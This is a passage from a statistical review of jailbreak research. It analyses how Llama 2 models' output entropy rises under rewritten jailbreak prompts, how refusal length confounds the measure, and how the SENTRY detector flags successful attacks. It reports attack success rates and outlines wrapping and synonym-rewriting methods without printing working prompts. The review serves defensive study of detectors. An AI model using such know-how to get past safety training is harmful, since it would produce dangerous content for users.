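| Fake news | 7B | 164.0 ± 45.0 | 338.6 ± 33.4 | 212.8 ± 43.1 |
| Fake news | 70B | 95.3 ± 39.2 | 261.3 ± 28.8 | 121.4 ± 28.2 |
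| Bomb-making | 7B | 144.3 ± 54.7 | 310.8 ± 32.7 | 181.6 ± 59.5 |
| Bomb-making | 70B | 90.2 ± 33.9 | 246.7 ± 36.1 | 93.3 ± 21.9 |
| White supremacy | 7B | 118.5 ± 47.5 | 389.5 ± 58.9 | 145.5 ± 35.6 |
| White supremacy | 70B | 79.0 ± 22.6 | 287.3 ± 28.4 | 131.6 ± 23.0 |

The six increases in entropy from plain to jailbreak prompts are far too large to be sampling error. The smallest, for the 70B model on bomb-making, is 156.5 nats, with a standard error of about 10 nats if the deviations describe the spread of the 25 answers. The 70B model also had lower entropy than the 7B model in all nine comparisons. Its entropy was 33% to 42% lower on the plain requests and 21% to 26% lower on the jailbreak prompts, so the relative gap between the models was smaller on the jailbreak prompts.

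### The simplified prompts

Steindl and colleagues also tested a possible defence. They instructed the 70B model to shorten and simplify each jailbreak prompt while keeping its main message. They then measured both models' entropy on the simplified prompts, which they describe as very similar to the original requests.

Simplification removed most of the rise in entropy. On fake news, bomb-making and white supremacy, it removed 72%, 78% and 90% of the rise for the 7B model, and 84%, 98% and 75% for the 70B model. On bomb-making, the 70B model's entropy came within 3.1 nats of its level for the plain request, which is well within sampling error. On white supremacy, it stayed 52.6 nats above that level, a difference of two-thirds and about eight standard errors. This gap is puzzling if the simplified prompt was really close to the plain request. The 70B model may have kept some of the rare vocabulary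 or the demand for a full explanation.

The simplified prompts do not reproduce the size pattern, since the 70B model had the larger proportional increase in entropy on only one topic, white supremacy. Relative to the plain requests, entropy was 1.30 times as high for the 7B model and 1.27 times as high for the 70B model on fake news, 1.26 and 1.03 times on bomb-making, and 1.23 and 1.67 times on white supremacy. This is a weak test because the simplified prompts were not supposed to work as jailbreaks, but it suggests that entropy does not rise proportionally more in larger models with every change of wording.

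The result is incomplete evidence for a defence because Steindl and colleagues measured entropy but did not report how often the models refused the simplified prompts. Low entropy does not guarantee refusal, since Vicuna also had low entropy on jailbreak prompts that it answered. They also did not test the simplification step on harmless prompts, where shortening a long and careful question could remove details that the user needs.

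### Ratio, difference and standardised shift

Steindl and colleagues observe that "the factor by which the entropy is increased" is larger for the 70B model. They print no factors, but their table is enough to calculate them, along with two other measures of the same change. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2008), in *The ratio of means method as an alternative to mean differences*, compare all three as ways of combining medical trials. If $m_0$ and $s_0$ are the mean and standard deviation for the plain request, and $m_1$ and $s_1$ are those for the jailbreak prompt, the measures are

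$$R = \frac{m_1}{m_0}, \qquad D = m_1 - m_0, \qquad d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(s_0^2 + s_1^2)/2}} .$$

$R$ is the ratio and $D$ the difference in nats. The standardised shift $d$ is the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the two sets of answers. For the 7B model on fake news, the ratio is 338.6 / 164.0, or 2.06, and the difference is 338.6 − 164.0, or 174.6 nats. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of (45.0² + 33.4²) / 2, or 39.6 nats, so the standardised shift is 174.6 / 39.6, or 4.4. The same arithmetic for the other five cases gives these values:

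| Topic | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 70B | Difference, 7B (nats) | Difference, 70B (nats) | Standardised shift, 7B | Standardised shift, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.06 | 2.74 | 174.6 | 166.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Bomb-making | 2.15 | 2.74 | 166.5 | 156.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| White supremacy | 3.29 | 3.64 | 271.0 | 208.3 | 5.1 | 8.1 |

On all three topics, the 70B model has the larger ratio and the larger standardised shift, while the 7B model has the larger difference.

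The ratio and the difference disagree because the models start from different levels. Suppose the small model starts at $a$ nats and gains $\Delta_a$, and the large model starts at a lower level $b$ and gains $\Delta_b$. The large model has the larger ratio if $\Delta_b / b > \Delta_a / a$, and the small model has the larger difference if $\Delta_b < \Delta_a$. Both conditions hold whenever

$$\frac{b}{a} < \frac{\Delta_b}{\Delta_a} < 1 .$$

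On fake news, the 70B model's starting entropy was 58% of the 7B model's, and its entropy increase was 95% as large. On bomb-making the figures were 63% and 94%, and on white supremacy 67% and 77%. The results for all three topics fall between the two limits.

The standardised shift measures how well the scores for the two prompts separate, which matters to anyone building a detector. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between the means would misclassify about 3% of answers at the table's lowest shift, 3.7, and about one in 40,000 at its highest, 8.1. These shifts are far above the 0.8 that, as Friedrich and colleagues note, researchers conventionally call large. However, the spread here comes only from sampling one model repeatedly on one prompt. A real detector would face many different prompts, whose scores would vary much more.

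The ranking by standardised shift also depends on which standard deviation the shift is divided by. Using the standard deviation for the plain request, the 70B model still has the larger standardised shift on every topic. Using the standard deviation for the jailbreak prompt reverses the order on bomb-making, where the 7B model scores 5.1 and the 70B model 4.3.

Steindl and colleagues do not distinguish between the scales in their wording. Right after the sentence about the factor, they write that "the increase in uncertainty is bigger for the larger model", which contradicts their own table if the increase is measured in nats. Their workshop poster omits the sentence about the factor but keeps the claim of a bigger "increase", so a reader could easily conclude that the 70B model's uncertainty rose by more nats. Their proposed explanation, that the larger model fits its training data more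 closely, also addresses a result that holds only on some scales.

This problem also arises in other fields. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, Bulbulia (2024) treats choosing an appropriate scale as part of stating a causal question, before any statistical analysis. According to *Annual Research Review*, an article on how neurodevelopmental disorders emerge, even the direction of an interaction between two groups can change with the scale. The article makes an exception for effects that are positive in one group and negative in the other. Entropy rose in both Llama 2 models, so this exception does not apply, and we cannot say which model's uncertainty changed more without specifying a scale.

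### Sampling error

A different set of 25 answers would have produced somewhat different means. Steindl and colleagues give no standard errors or significance tests, but their table allows a rough independent estimate, on the assumption that the reported deviations are across the 25 answers to each prompt. Friedrich and colleagues approximate the variance of the logarithm of a ratio as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln R) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\frac{s_1}{m_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_0}{m_0}\right)^2\right],$$

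where $n$ is the number of answers per prompt. For the difference, the variance is $(s_0^2 + s_1^2)/n$. Since the two models' answers are independent, the variance of the gap between the models is the sum of their separate variances.

For fake news, the logarithms of the two ratios are 1.009 for the 70B model and 0.725 for the 7B model, a gap of 0.284. Their variances are 0.0073 and 0.0034, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum, 0.103. The gap is therefore 2.7 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of about 2 for a result that chance would rarely produce. The table shows the same comparison for each topic, with 95% intervals in brackets.

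| Topic | 70B ratio divided by 7B ratio | Standard errors from no gap | 7B difference minus 70B difference (nats) | Standard errors from no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 1.33 (1.08 to 1.63) | 2.7 | 8.6 (−20.5 to 37.7) | 0.6 |
| Bomb-making | 1.27 (1.02 to 1.58) | 2.1 | 10.0 (−21.6 to 41.6) | 0.6 |
| White supremacy | 1.11 (0.90 to 1.36) | 1.0 | 62.7 (29.8 to 95.6) | 3.7 |

The 70B model's larger ratio is clear on fake news, borderline on bomb-making and indistinguishable from chance on white supremacy. The bomb-making result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three topics, which raises the threshold to about 2.4 standard errors. The 7B model's larger difference is clear only on white supremacy. By a similar approximation, the 70B model's standardised shift is larger than the 7B model's by roughly 0.5, 1.1 and 2.9 standard errors, so it too is clearly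 larger only on white supremacy.

Combining the topics, with more weight on the more precise estimates, makes both gaps clearer. The 70B model's ratio is 1.23 times the 7B model's (interval 1.09 to 1.39), while the 7B model's rise is 25 nats larger (interval 7 to 43). For these prompts, the 70B model's larger ratio and the 7B model's larger rise in nats are probably both real rather than due to sampling.

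Those intervals cover only the variation from sampling new answers to the same three prompts. Knowing how the results would vary with new prompts would be more useful, but for that the sample size is three. With each topic treated as one observation, the average ratio gap is still 1.23, but its 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 1.56. The average difference gap is 27 nats, with an interval from −50 to 104. Both intervals include the possibility of no gap. They may also be too narrow, because the three jailbreak prompts share so much wording that they are hardly independent.

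These results depend on what the published standard deviations describe. The caption's only description is "predictive entropy of the responses", which most naturally refers to the spread across answers. If each deviation instead described the spread of repeated estimates, each already an average of 25 answers, the standard errors would be five times as large and none of the gaps on individual topics would be distinguishable from chance. The approximation for the ratio is a smaller concern. In simulations by Friedrich and colleagues, it had little bias when the standard deviation was 10% or 40% of the mean. The range here is 10% to 41%, although the simulated effects were much smaller.

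### Limits of the design

Steindl and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one type of attack and three prompts, and call for tests of other jailbreak methods. A role-play prompt or an optimised string might change the two models' entropy in different proportions.

Two models also cannot establish a trend, because any two sizes will differ in one direction or the other. A third model would at least show whether the ratio rises steadily. Meta released a 13B chat model alongside the other two, but Steindl and colleagues did not include it.

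The experiment had no harmless prompts either. Harmless requests rewritten with the same rules would show how much of the rise comes from convoluted wording alone, and whether 250 to 390 nats is unusual for an answer of up to 600 tokens or typical of Llama 2's long answers.

Perhaps the most serious gap is that nobody knows how many of the sampled answers complied. Steindl and colleagues say that the rewritten prompts have a low chance of rejection, but they give no count and no separate success rates for the two models. If the 7B and 70B models refused at different rates, their entropy figures would describe different mixtures of refusals and answers.

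Their follow-up work did not settle the question of size. Rubenbauer and colleagues tested eight models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and cite limited computing resources as the reason for testing only smaller ones. For the 7B version of Llama 2, the average score over the first ten tokens of each answer rose from 0.01 on plain harmful requests to 0.42 on jailbreak prompts, 94% of which the model answered. The ratio is about 42, compared with 2.1 to 3.3 for the same model in the earlier experiment. The attack and the measure were both different, but much of the contrast comes from a baseline so close to zero that the rounded scores are consistent with any ratio from about 28 to 85.

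## Answer length and the change from refusing to answering

Steindl and colleagues report total entropy over whole answers, so a jailbreak prompt can raise the figure just by making the answers longer. A plain harmful request usually gets a standard refusal, while a successful jailbreak prompt gets an open-ended answer that may run to hundreds of tokens. The total can therefore double or triple while the average entropy per token stays the same.

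### How longer answers raise the total

If a refusal averages $L_0$ tokens with $h_0$ nats per token, and a jailbreak answer averages $L_1$ tokens with $h_1$ nats per token, the ratio of their total entropies is approximately

$$R = \frac{L_1}{L_0}\times\frac{h_1}{h_0}.$$

A ratio of 2.5 could come from answers 2.5 times as long, from 2.5 times as much uncertainty per token, or from a smaller increase in both.

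It is tempting to suppose that entropy rises because the model wavers between refusing and complying, but wavering adds almost nothing. If the model refuses with probability $q$, its total entropy is

$$H = H_{\text{choice}} + q\,H_{\text{refusals}} + (1-q)\,H_{\text{compliant answers}}.$$

The choice between refusing and answering adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of entropy, while the smallest increase in the Llama 2 experiment was 156.5 nats. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) show in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that total entropy is the uncertainty about an answer's length plus the uncertainty about its content once the length is known. With a cap of 600 tokens, the length part is at most ln 600, or 6.4 nats. Nearly all of the total comes from the wording, which is why they treat length as a major confounder when comparing models.

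### How short the refusals would have to be

If every jailbreak answer in the Llama 2 experiment had reached the 600-token cap and per-token entropy had not changed, the refusals would have averaged 600 tokens divided by the entropy ratio. For the 7B model on fake news, that is 600 / 2.06, or 291 tokens.

| Topic | Refusal length needed, 7B (tokens) | Refusal length needed, 70B (tokens) | How much shorter for 70B |
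|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 291 | 219 | 25% |
| Bomb-making | 279 | 219 | 21% |
| White supremacy | 183 | 165 | 10% |

Somewhat shorter refusals by the 70B model would therefore be enough to produce its larger ratios, even if jailbreak prompts did not change either model's certainty about individual tokens. On fake news, the 70B model's entropy for the plain request was 58% of the 7B model's. In this scenario, the 70B model would have 77% as much entropy per token and write 75% as many tokens, which multiply to give 58%.

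Steindl and colleagues do not report answer lengths, but their standard deviations suggest that most jailbreak answers reached the cap. The deviations are 27% to 41% of the mean for plain requests and only 10% to 15% for jailbreak prompts. Totals vary less when all the answers stop at the same length. Longer answers also average out more chance variation, but not enough to explain the drop. For the 70B model on fake news, going from 219 to 600 tokens would reduce the relative spread from 41% to about 25%, while the reported figure is 11%.

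The same standard deviations make it unlikely that the 7B model's smaller ratio came from many refusals of jailbreak prompts. To explain the gap on fake news that way, the 7B model would have had to refuse 39% of the time, with compliant answers averaging about 450 nats and refusals 164. That mixture would have a standard deviation of at least 139 nats, but the reported value is 33.4. This reasoning assumes that the standard deviations describe individual answers and that the model refuses jailbreak prompts in much the same way as it refuses plain requests.

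If the jailbreak answers ended before reaching the cap, the refusals would also have to be shorter. With jailbreak answers of 450 tokens, the refusals would have to be between 137 and 218 tokens long for the 7B model and between 124 and 165 for the 70B model.

### Published lengths of Llama 2 refusals

Llama 2 can write refusals of 200 tokens or more. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) quotes the start of a 325-token refusal by the 7B chat model. Rubenbauer and colleagues measured answer lengths for seven models with a cap of 250 tokens. They do not state the unit of length, but it is almost certainly tokens, because the highest medians are 250 and 251.

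| Model | Median length, plain harmful requests | Median length, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 209.5 | 250 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 27.5 | 230 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19 | 123.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.5 | 251 |
| Falcon3 7B Instruct | 71.5 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 251 | 160.5 |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 216 | 249 |

The Llama 3 results are consistent with short refusals and long answers. Llama 2 refusals are much longer, and their median of 209.5 tokens is within the range of 183 to 291 that would explain the whole 7B result. This median is below the cap, so the cap could not have lowered it. If jailbreak answers were 600 tokens long, length alone would multiply total entropy by about 2.9, compared with the observed ratios of 2.1, 2.2 and 3.3.

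Per-token entropy may even have fallen on two of the three topics. Dividing the 7B model's total entropy by 209.5 tokens for the refusals and 600 for the jailbreak answers gives per-token values that fall from 0.78 to 0.56 nats on fake news and from 0.69 to 0.52 on bomb-making, but rise from 0.57 to 0.65 on white supremacy. These figures are rough because the refusal length comes from other requests and from greedy decoding.

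Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Furina*, measured per-token entropy directly and found that it rose only modestly for Llama 2 7B across rewritten harmful requests, from 0.345 to 0.435 (26%). If per-token entropy rose by that proportion, the 7B model's refusals would need to average 230 to 366 tokens for length to account for the rest of the increase in total entropy. The 325-token refusal is within that range, but the median of 209.5 tokens is below it.

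There seems to be no published refusal length for the 70B model, and the evidence on whether larger models refuse more briefly is indirect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the style of refusals to 200 harmful prompts, recording features such as apologies, moral judgements and offers of other help. The frequency of these features differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Bare refusals, with no reason given, made up 68% of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals and 77% of the 8B model's, which if anything suggests that the larger model's refusals are longer. The average difference was greater between Qwen3 8B and 32B, at 8.7 points, and apologies rose from 14% to 61%. Refusal style can therefore change with size in some model families, but the study did not test Llama 2.

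### Scores for the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens of every answer, which largely removed length from the comparison. They did this to build SENTRY, a detector that flags a possible jailbreak when an answer's TokenSAR score is high. TokenSAR is a weighted average, so long answers do not automatically score higher.

The researchers used another language model to write the harmless requests, on creative, educational and technical subjects, and took the harmful ones from a public collection. To make the jailbreak prompts, they put the same kind of wrapping text around each harmful request. They chose this wrapping because it had worked on Llama 3 8B, where 47 of 50 attempts succeeded according to a manual check. It had little effect on Llama 2, so they used a different wrapping for that model. Neither wrapping worked on Falcon3.

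The table shows the interquartile mean of the scores for all eight models.

| Model | Harmless requests | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Change from plain to jailbreak | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | +0.41 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | +0.32 | 0% | 100% |
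| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | +0.99 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | +0.55 | 0% | 94% |
| Falcon3 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | +0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | +0.45 | 62% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | +0.65 | 94% | 100% |

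Scores rose sharply in six of the eight models, so uncertainty can rise even when every answer has the same length. Llama 3 8B's scores were nearly the same with 250 tokens per answer as with ten: 0.13, 0.11 and 0.45 for the three kinds of prompt. The higher uncertainty of its jailbreak answers was therefore not confined to their opening words.

The table offers little evidence about the effect of model size. The score rose by 0.32 in Llama 3 8B and by 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B, though both have the same number of parameters. The increase in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, 0.55, falls between the two.

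### How well the scores detect jailbreaks

SENTRY's threshold is the third quartile of the scores for harmless requests, so an operator can set it without attacking the model, but SENTRY flags about a quarter of harmless requests by design. The next table compares SENTRY with an unweighted average of the ten tokens' negative log-probabilities and with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text. Precision is the share of flagged answers that came from successful attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged.

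| Model | SENTRY precision / recall | Unweighted average precision / recall | Llama Guard precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 / 0.98 | 0.43 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
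| Vicuna 13B | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.85 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.15 |

SENTRY detected almost every successful attack on the four Llama models. The comparison puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage because it also saw only ten tokens per answer, and Rubenbauer and colleagues note that it needs much more text to work. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 to 0.82 for the Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 for Vicuna and 0.35 for Falcon3.

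Precision would be far lower in ordinary use, where jailbreak prompts are rare. If one prompt in a hundred were a successful jailbreak and the rest were harmless, about 4% of the flagged answers would come from real attacks. The threshold also depends on which harmless requests are used to set it. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from another collection, the upper quartile for harmless requests was 0.34 instead of 0.21. They consider the smaller sample fairly representative, but a threshold of 0.34 would miss more than a quarter of the 50 jailbreak prompts, whose lower quartile was 0.33.

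### Models that already answered plain requests

If scores rise because the model stops refusing, they should rise only in models that refuse plain harmful requests and answer jailbreak prompts. Six of the eight models fit this pattern. The four Llama models changed from refusing to answering, and their scores rose. Scores barely changed for Falcon3, which refused both kinds of prompt, and Vicuna, which mostly answered both. Mistral and the distilled DeepSeek model appear to contradict the explanation, because they answered most plain requests and their scores still rose, by 0.45 and 0.65 respectively.

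Mistral may be less of an exception than it looks. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword search for refusals works poorly for Mistral, which, like Vicuna, has no standard refusal phrase. Mistral may therefore have refused some of the 62% of plain requests that were counted as answered. If it refused many of them, it also changed from refusing to answering.

The 94% for the DeepSeek model is even weaker evidence. Distilled DeepSeek models write out their reasoning before they reply, so their first ten tokens will seldom include a refusal, even if one comes later.

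The model's jailbreak quartiles are probably identical, at 0.81, because most of its answers open with the same phrase. The wrapping text was the same for all 50 prompts and greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the model could easily have begun most of its answers with the same ten tokens. Rubenbauer and colleagues do not discuss the quartiles or print the answers, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the 0.81 describes one repeated phrase and offers little evidence about the model's uncertainty over harmful requests in general.

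The detection results also cast doubt on both exceptions. For the DeepSeek model, the unweighted average flagged none of the successful attacks. If its threshold followed the same rule as SENTRY's, all those answers scored below the top quarter of harmless answers, and the apparent rise came from the relevance weights. For Mistral, the unweighted average flagged only 28% of successful attacks. For the four Llama models, where answers clearly replaced refusals, it flagged at least 94%.

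### Jailbreak answers and harmless answers

Refusals were not always more certain than ordinary answers, which is a harder problem for the refusal explanation. In Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, the scores for refused plain requests were between 0.12 and 0.23, and those for harmless requests were 0.15 or 0.16. A change from refusing to answering should therefore not have moved the scores much on its own, but the jailbreak scores were roughly three to eight times the harmless ones. The change accounts for a sizeable part of the rise only in Llama 2, whose refusals scored 0.01, and even there the jailbreak score was three times the harmless one.

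Something else about the jailbreak prompts must have raised the uncertainty of the first ten tokens, and the wrapping text is an obvious candidate. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that unexpected text makes a model's next tokens less predictable, even when the text is harmless. When they replaced the model's own earlier output with random tokens, uncertainty jumped, then fell as the model continued writing. In a simulated task, feedback that disrupted the model's plan or consisted of noise also raised uncertainty, though less in heavily aligned models.

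Vicuna does not fit this account well, since its score fell even though it received the same strange wrapping as most of the other models. The experiment lacks a control that puts harmless requests inside the jailbreak wrapping. If those requests scored as high as the harmful ones, the rise would have little to do with safety training.

### Why refusals begin so predictably

Llama 2's refusals have close to zero entropy over their first ten tokens, but their total entropy exceeds 100 nats for the 7B model. Both can be true if the model starts with a stock phrase and then varies its wording. Qi and colleagues found that 96.1% of the 7B chat model's answers to 330 harmful requests opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Similarly, according to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gives the first token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests and spreads its probability more evenly on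 harmless ones.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. They also started the pretrained Llama 2 7B model's answers to harmful requests with a refusal phrase, which cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training it to produce the opening is almost enough to make it refuse.

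*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also finds the largest differences in about the first ten tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. The pretrained model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun, so the training signal concentrates on the opening.

If a jailbreak prompt changes the opening, the rest of the answer comes from a distribution that safety training has hardly affected. This would explain why the first ten tokens separate refusals from compliant answers so well in Llama 2. It also means that uncertainty scores from short openings exaggerate the difference between whole refusals and whole compliant answers in a model like Llama 2, whose refusals become less predictable as they go on.

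Newer training methods affect tokens later in the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model throughout the trained model's answers to safety prompts. Models trained this way may show a different pattern of uncertainty from Llama 2, even under the same jailbreak prompts.

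### Alignment, output diversity and size

Alignment, the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining, also makes a model's answers to ordinary requests less varied. Yang and colleagues measure this with the branching factor, the exponential of per-token entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from pretrained and aligned Llama models on tasks such as exam questions, news and stories. Alignment typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to entropy falling from 2.48 to 0.18 nats per token.

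A few words in an aligned model's style can narrow a pretrained model's output in a similar way. Whenever the pretrained 70B model was unsure of its next token, Yang and colleagues let the aligned 8B model supply one word. The 8B model supplied most of these words early in the answer, and the 70B model's branching factor then dropped. They conclude that alignment steers a model towards predictable continuations it had already learned, much as Qi and colleagues found for refusals.

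Yang and colleagues compared how alignment, size, model generation and prompt complexity affect the branching factor, and alignment accounted for nearly 80% or more of the combined effect on every task. The 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat are both aligned, but a modest difference in how strongly alignment narrowed their refusals could easily outweigh the direct effect of size on their starting entropies.

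There is no consistent sign that alignment narrows the output of larger models more than that of smaller ones. On science and mathematics questions, with answers sampled at a lower temperature, alignment reduced the branching factor from 1.35 to 1.31 in an 8B Llama model and from 1.31 to 1.28 in a 70B one. Both are reductions of about 10% when measured in nats per token.

OLMo 2, an open model family whose developers released versions from each stage of training, showed a larger difference between model sizes on story writing. In the 7B model, training on example answers cut the branching factor by 42.3% and training on preferred answers cut it by 20.5%. The cuts in the 13B model were 14.9% and 25.6%, so the smaller model's branching factor fell more overall. Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to training recipes as well as scale. Stories are also a poor guide to refusals. Someone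 would have to sample both Llama 2 models again and count the tokens to find out whether the 70B model's refusals were shorter or more uniform than the 7B model's.

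## Explanations from what larger models have learned

Answer length and the change from refusing to answering could account for much of the Llama 2 result, whatever the two models learned in pretraining. Three other explanations involve differences in what they learned. The closer-fit explanation is that a larger model matches its training data more closely, so its uncertainty rises more when a prompt departs from that data. The constant-increase explanation is that unfamiliar text raises every model's uncertainty by about the same amount, which is a larger proportional increase for a model whose uncertainty starts lower. The comprehension explanation is that a larger model can decode a disguised request that a smaller model misreads.

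If the larger model starts with lower entropy, as it did in the Llama 2 experiment, the explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | Rise in nats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Closer fit | Larger in the larger model | Larger in the larger model |
| Constant cost | The same in both models | Larger in the larger model |
| Comprehension | Depends on how the smaller model responds to a prompt it misreads | Depends on the same thing |

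### Closer fit to the training data

Steindl and colleagues suggest that the 7B model may fit its training data less well because it has fewer parameters, so moving a prompt away from that data affects the 70B model more. They did not test this explanation. Taken literally, it implies that uncertainty, measured in nats, should rise more in the 70B model, but it rose more in the 7B model on all three topics.

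The premise that larger models fit better is well supported. A model's loss on a text is the average negative log-probability, in nats per token, that it gives to the tokens of that text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls steadily with the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. By this formula, doubling the size lowers the loss by about 5%, and going from 7B to 70B lowers it by about 16%.

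A model can fit its training data well by learning general patterns, which also help with new text, or by memorising details, which help only with text it has already seen. A better fit therefore does not by itself make unfamiliar text harder to predict. But memorising such details, called overfitting, would give a clear reason for the larger model's predictions to worsen more than the smaller model's on text unlike the training data.

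Overfitting in pretraining seems unlikely for either Llama 2 model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how many training tokens, $D$, a model needs to keep the effect of overfitting on its loss below about 0.02 nats per token:

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}.$$

That comes to about 96 billion tokens for a 7B model and 530 billion for a 70B model, and Meta trained both on 2 trillion. The estimates are a long extrapolation, since the largest model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters, but 2 trillion is well above both.

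Steindl and colleagues describe jailbreaks as prompts pushed away from the aligned distribution, so their explanation may make more sense if "training data" means the data used for safety training, which is much smaller than the pretraining data. If the 70B model had overfitted those safety examples more than the 7B model, it might refuse familiar requests in more uniform words and respond less predictably to unfamiliar ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on Llama 2.

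### Rare words and missing context

The closer-fit explanation also implies that a larger model's advantage should shrink on less familiar text. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found that the advantage grows on rare words. They were investigating why larger models are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. They used models of different sizes from four families to measure the surprisal of every word, which is its negative log-probability given the preceding text. The texts included stories, newspaper editorials and a novel, and the researchers sorted the words into five groups by frequency.

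The gap in surprisal between larger and smaller models was widest for the rarest fifth of words. The larger models predicted those words so much better that their predictions no longer matched human reading times, because rare words are harder for people to predict than for the models.

In Pythia, a family of models with public versions from many stages of training, larger models had little advantage during the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when all the models were mainly learning common words. The larger models began to outperform the smaller ones from step 2,000, and by the end of training the gap was greater for rarer words.

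This result is relevant to the attack in the Llama 2 experiment, which replaces common words with rarer synonyms. A 70B model should predict those synonyms better than a 7B model. However, the rare words that Oh and colleagues studied appeared in normal prose, where the surrounding text helps a model to predict them. A jailbreak prompt may combine several rare words in a way that no writer normally would. In a preliminary analysis, Oh and colleagues also found very little difference in surprisal among the largest models, so the advantage of 70B over 7B may be modest.

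A second experiment in the same study gives the closer-fit explanation some support. Oh and colleagues let the Pythia models see only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each rare word. Shortening the context raised surprisal in every model, and more so in the larger ones. Larger models had learned to use information from further back, so their predictions worsened more without it.

Steindl and colleagues have a similar idea, that a model that has learned more from normal conditions can lose more when those conditions change. But cutting the context removes information, while a jailbreak prompt adds unusual text and leaves the whole request visible. The larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words, so a long context was not their only advantage.

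### A constant cost for unfamiliar text

The constant-offset explanation does not require larger models to be more fragile. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured loss on books, Wikipedia and a broader crawl of the web. As model size increased, loss on these texts fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution, with "a roughly constant offset" between them.

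A constant offset alone gives the larger model a larger ratio. Suppose unfamiliar text adds 1 nat per token to every model's loss. A small model that goes from 2.5 to 3.5 has a ratio of 1.40, and a large model that goes from 2.0 to 3.0 has a ratio of 1.50. In general, if $L$ is the loss on familiar text and $c$ is the offset, the ratio is

$$\frac{L + c}{L} = 1 + \frac{c}{L},$$

which rises as $L$ falls.

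The Llama 2 figures fit this pattern fairly well on two of the three topics. If the 70B model's entropy had risen by as many nats as the 7B model's, its ratios would have been 2.83 on fake news, 2.85 on bomb-making and 4.43 on white supremacy. The actual ratios were 2.74 on each of the first two topics, which is within sampling error of the prediction, and 3.64 on white supremacy, which is well below it. Even a perfect match would not establish the cause, because total entropy could also rise equally if both models wrote longer answers.

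### How constant the cost is

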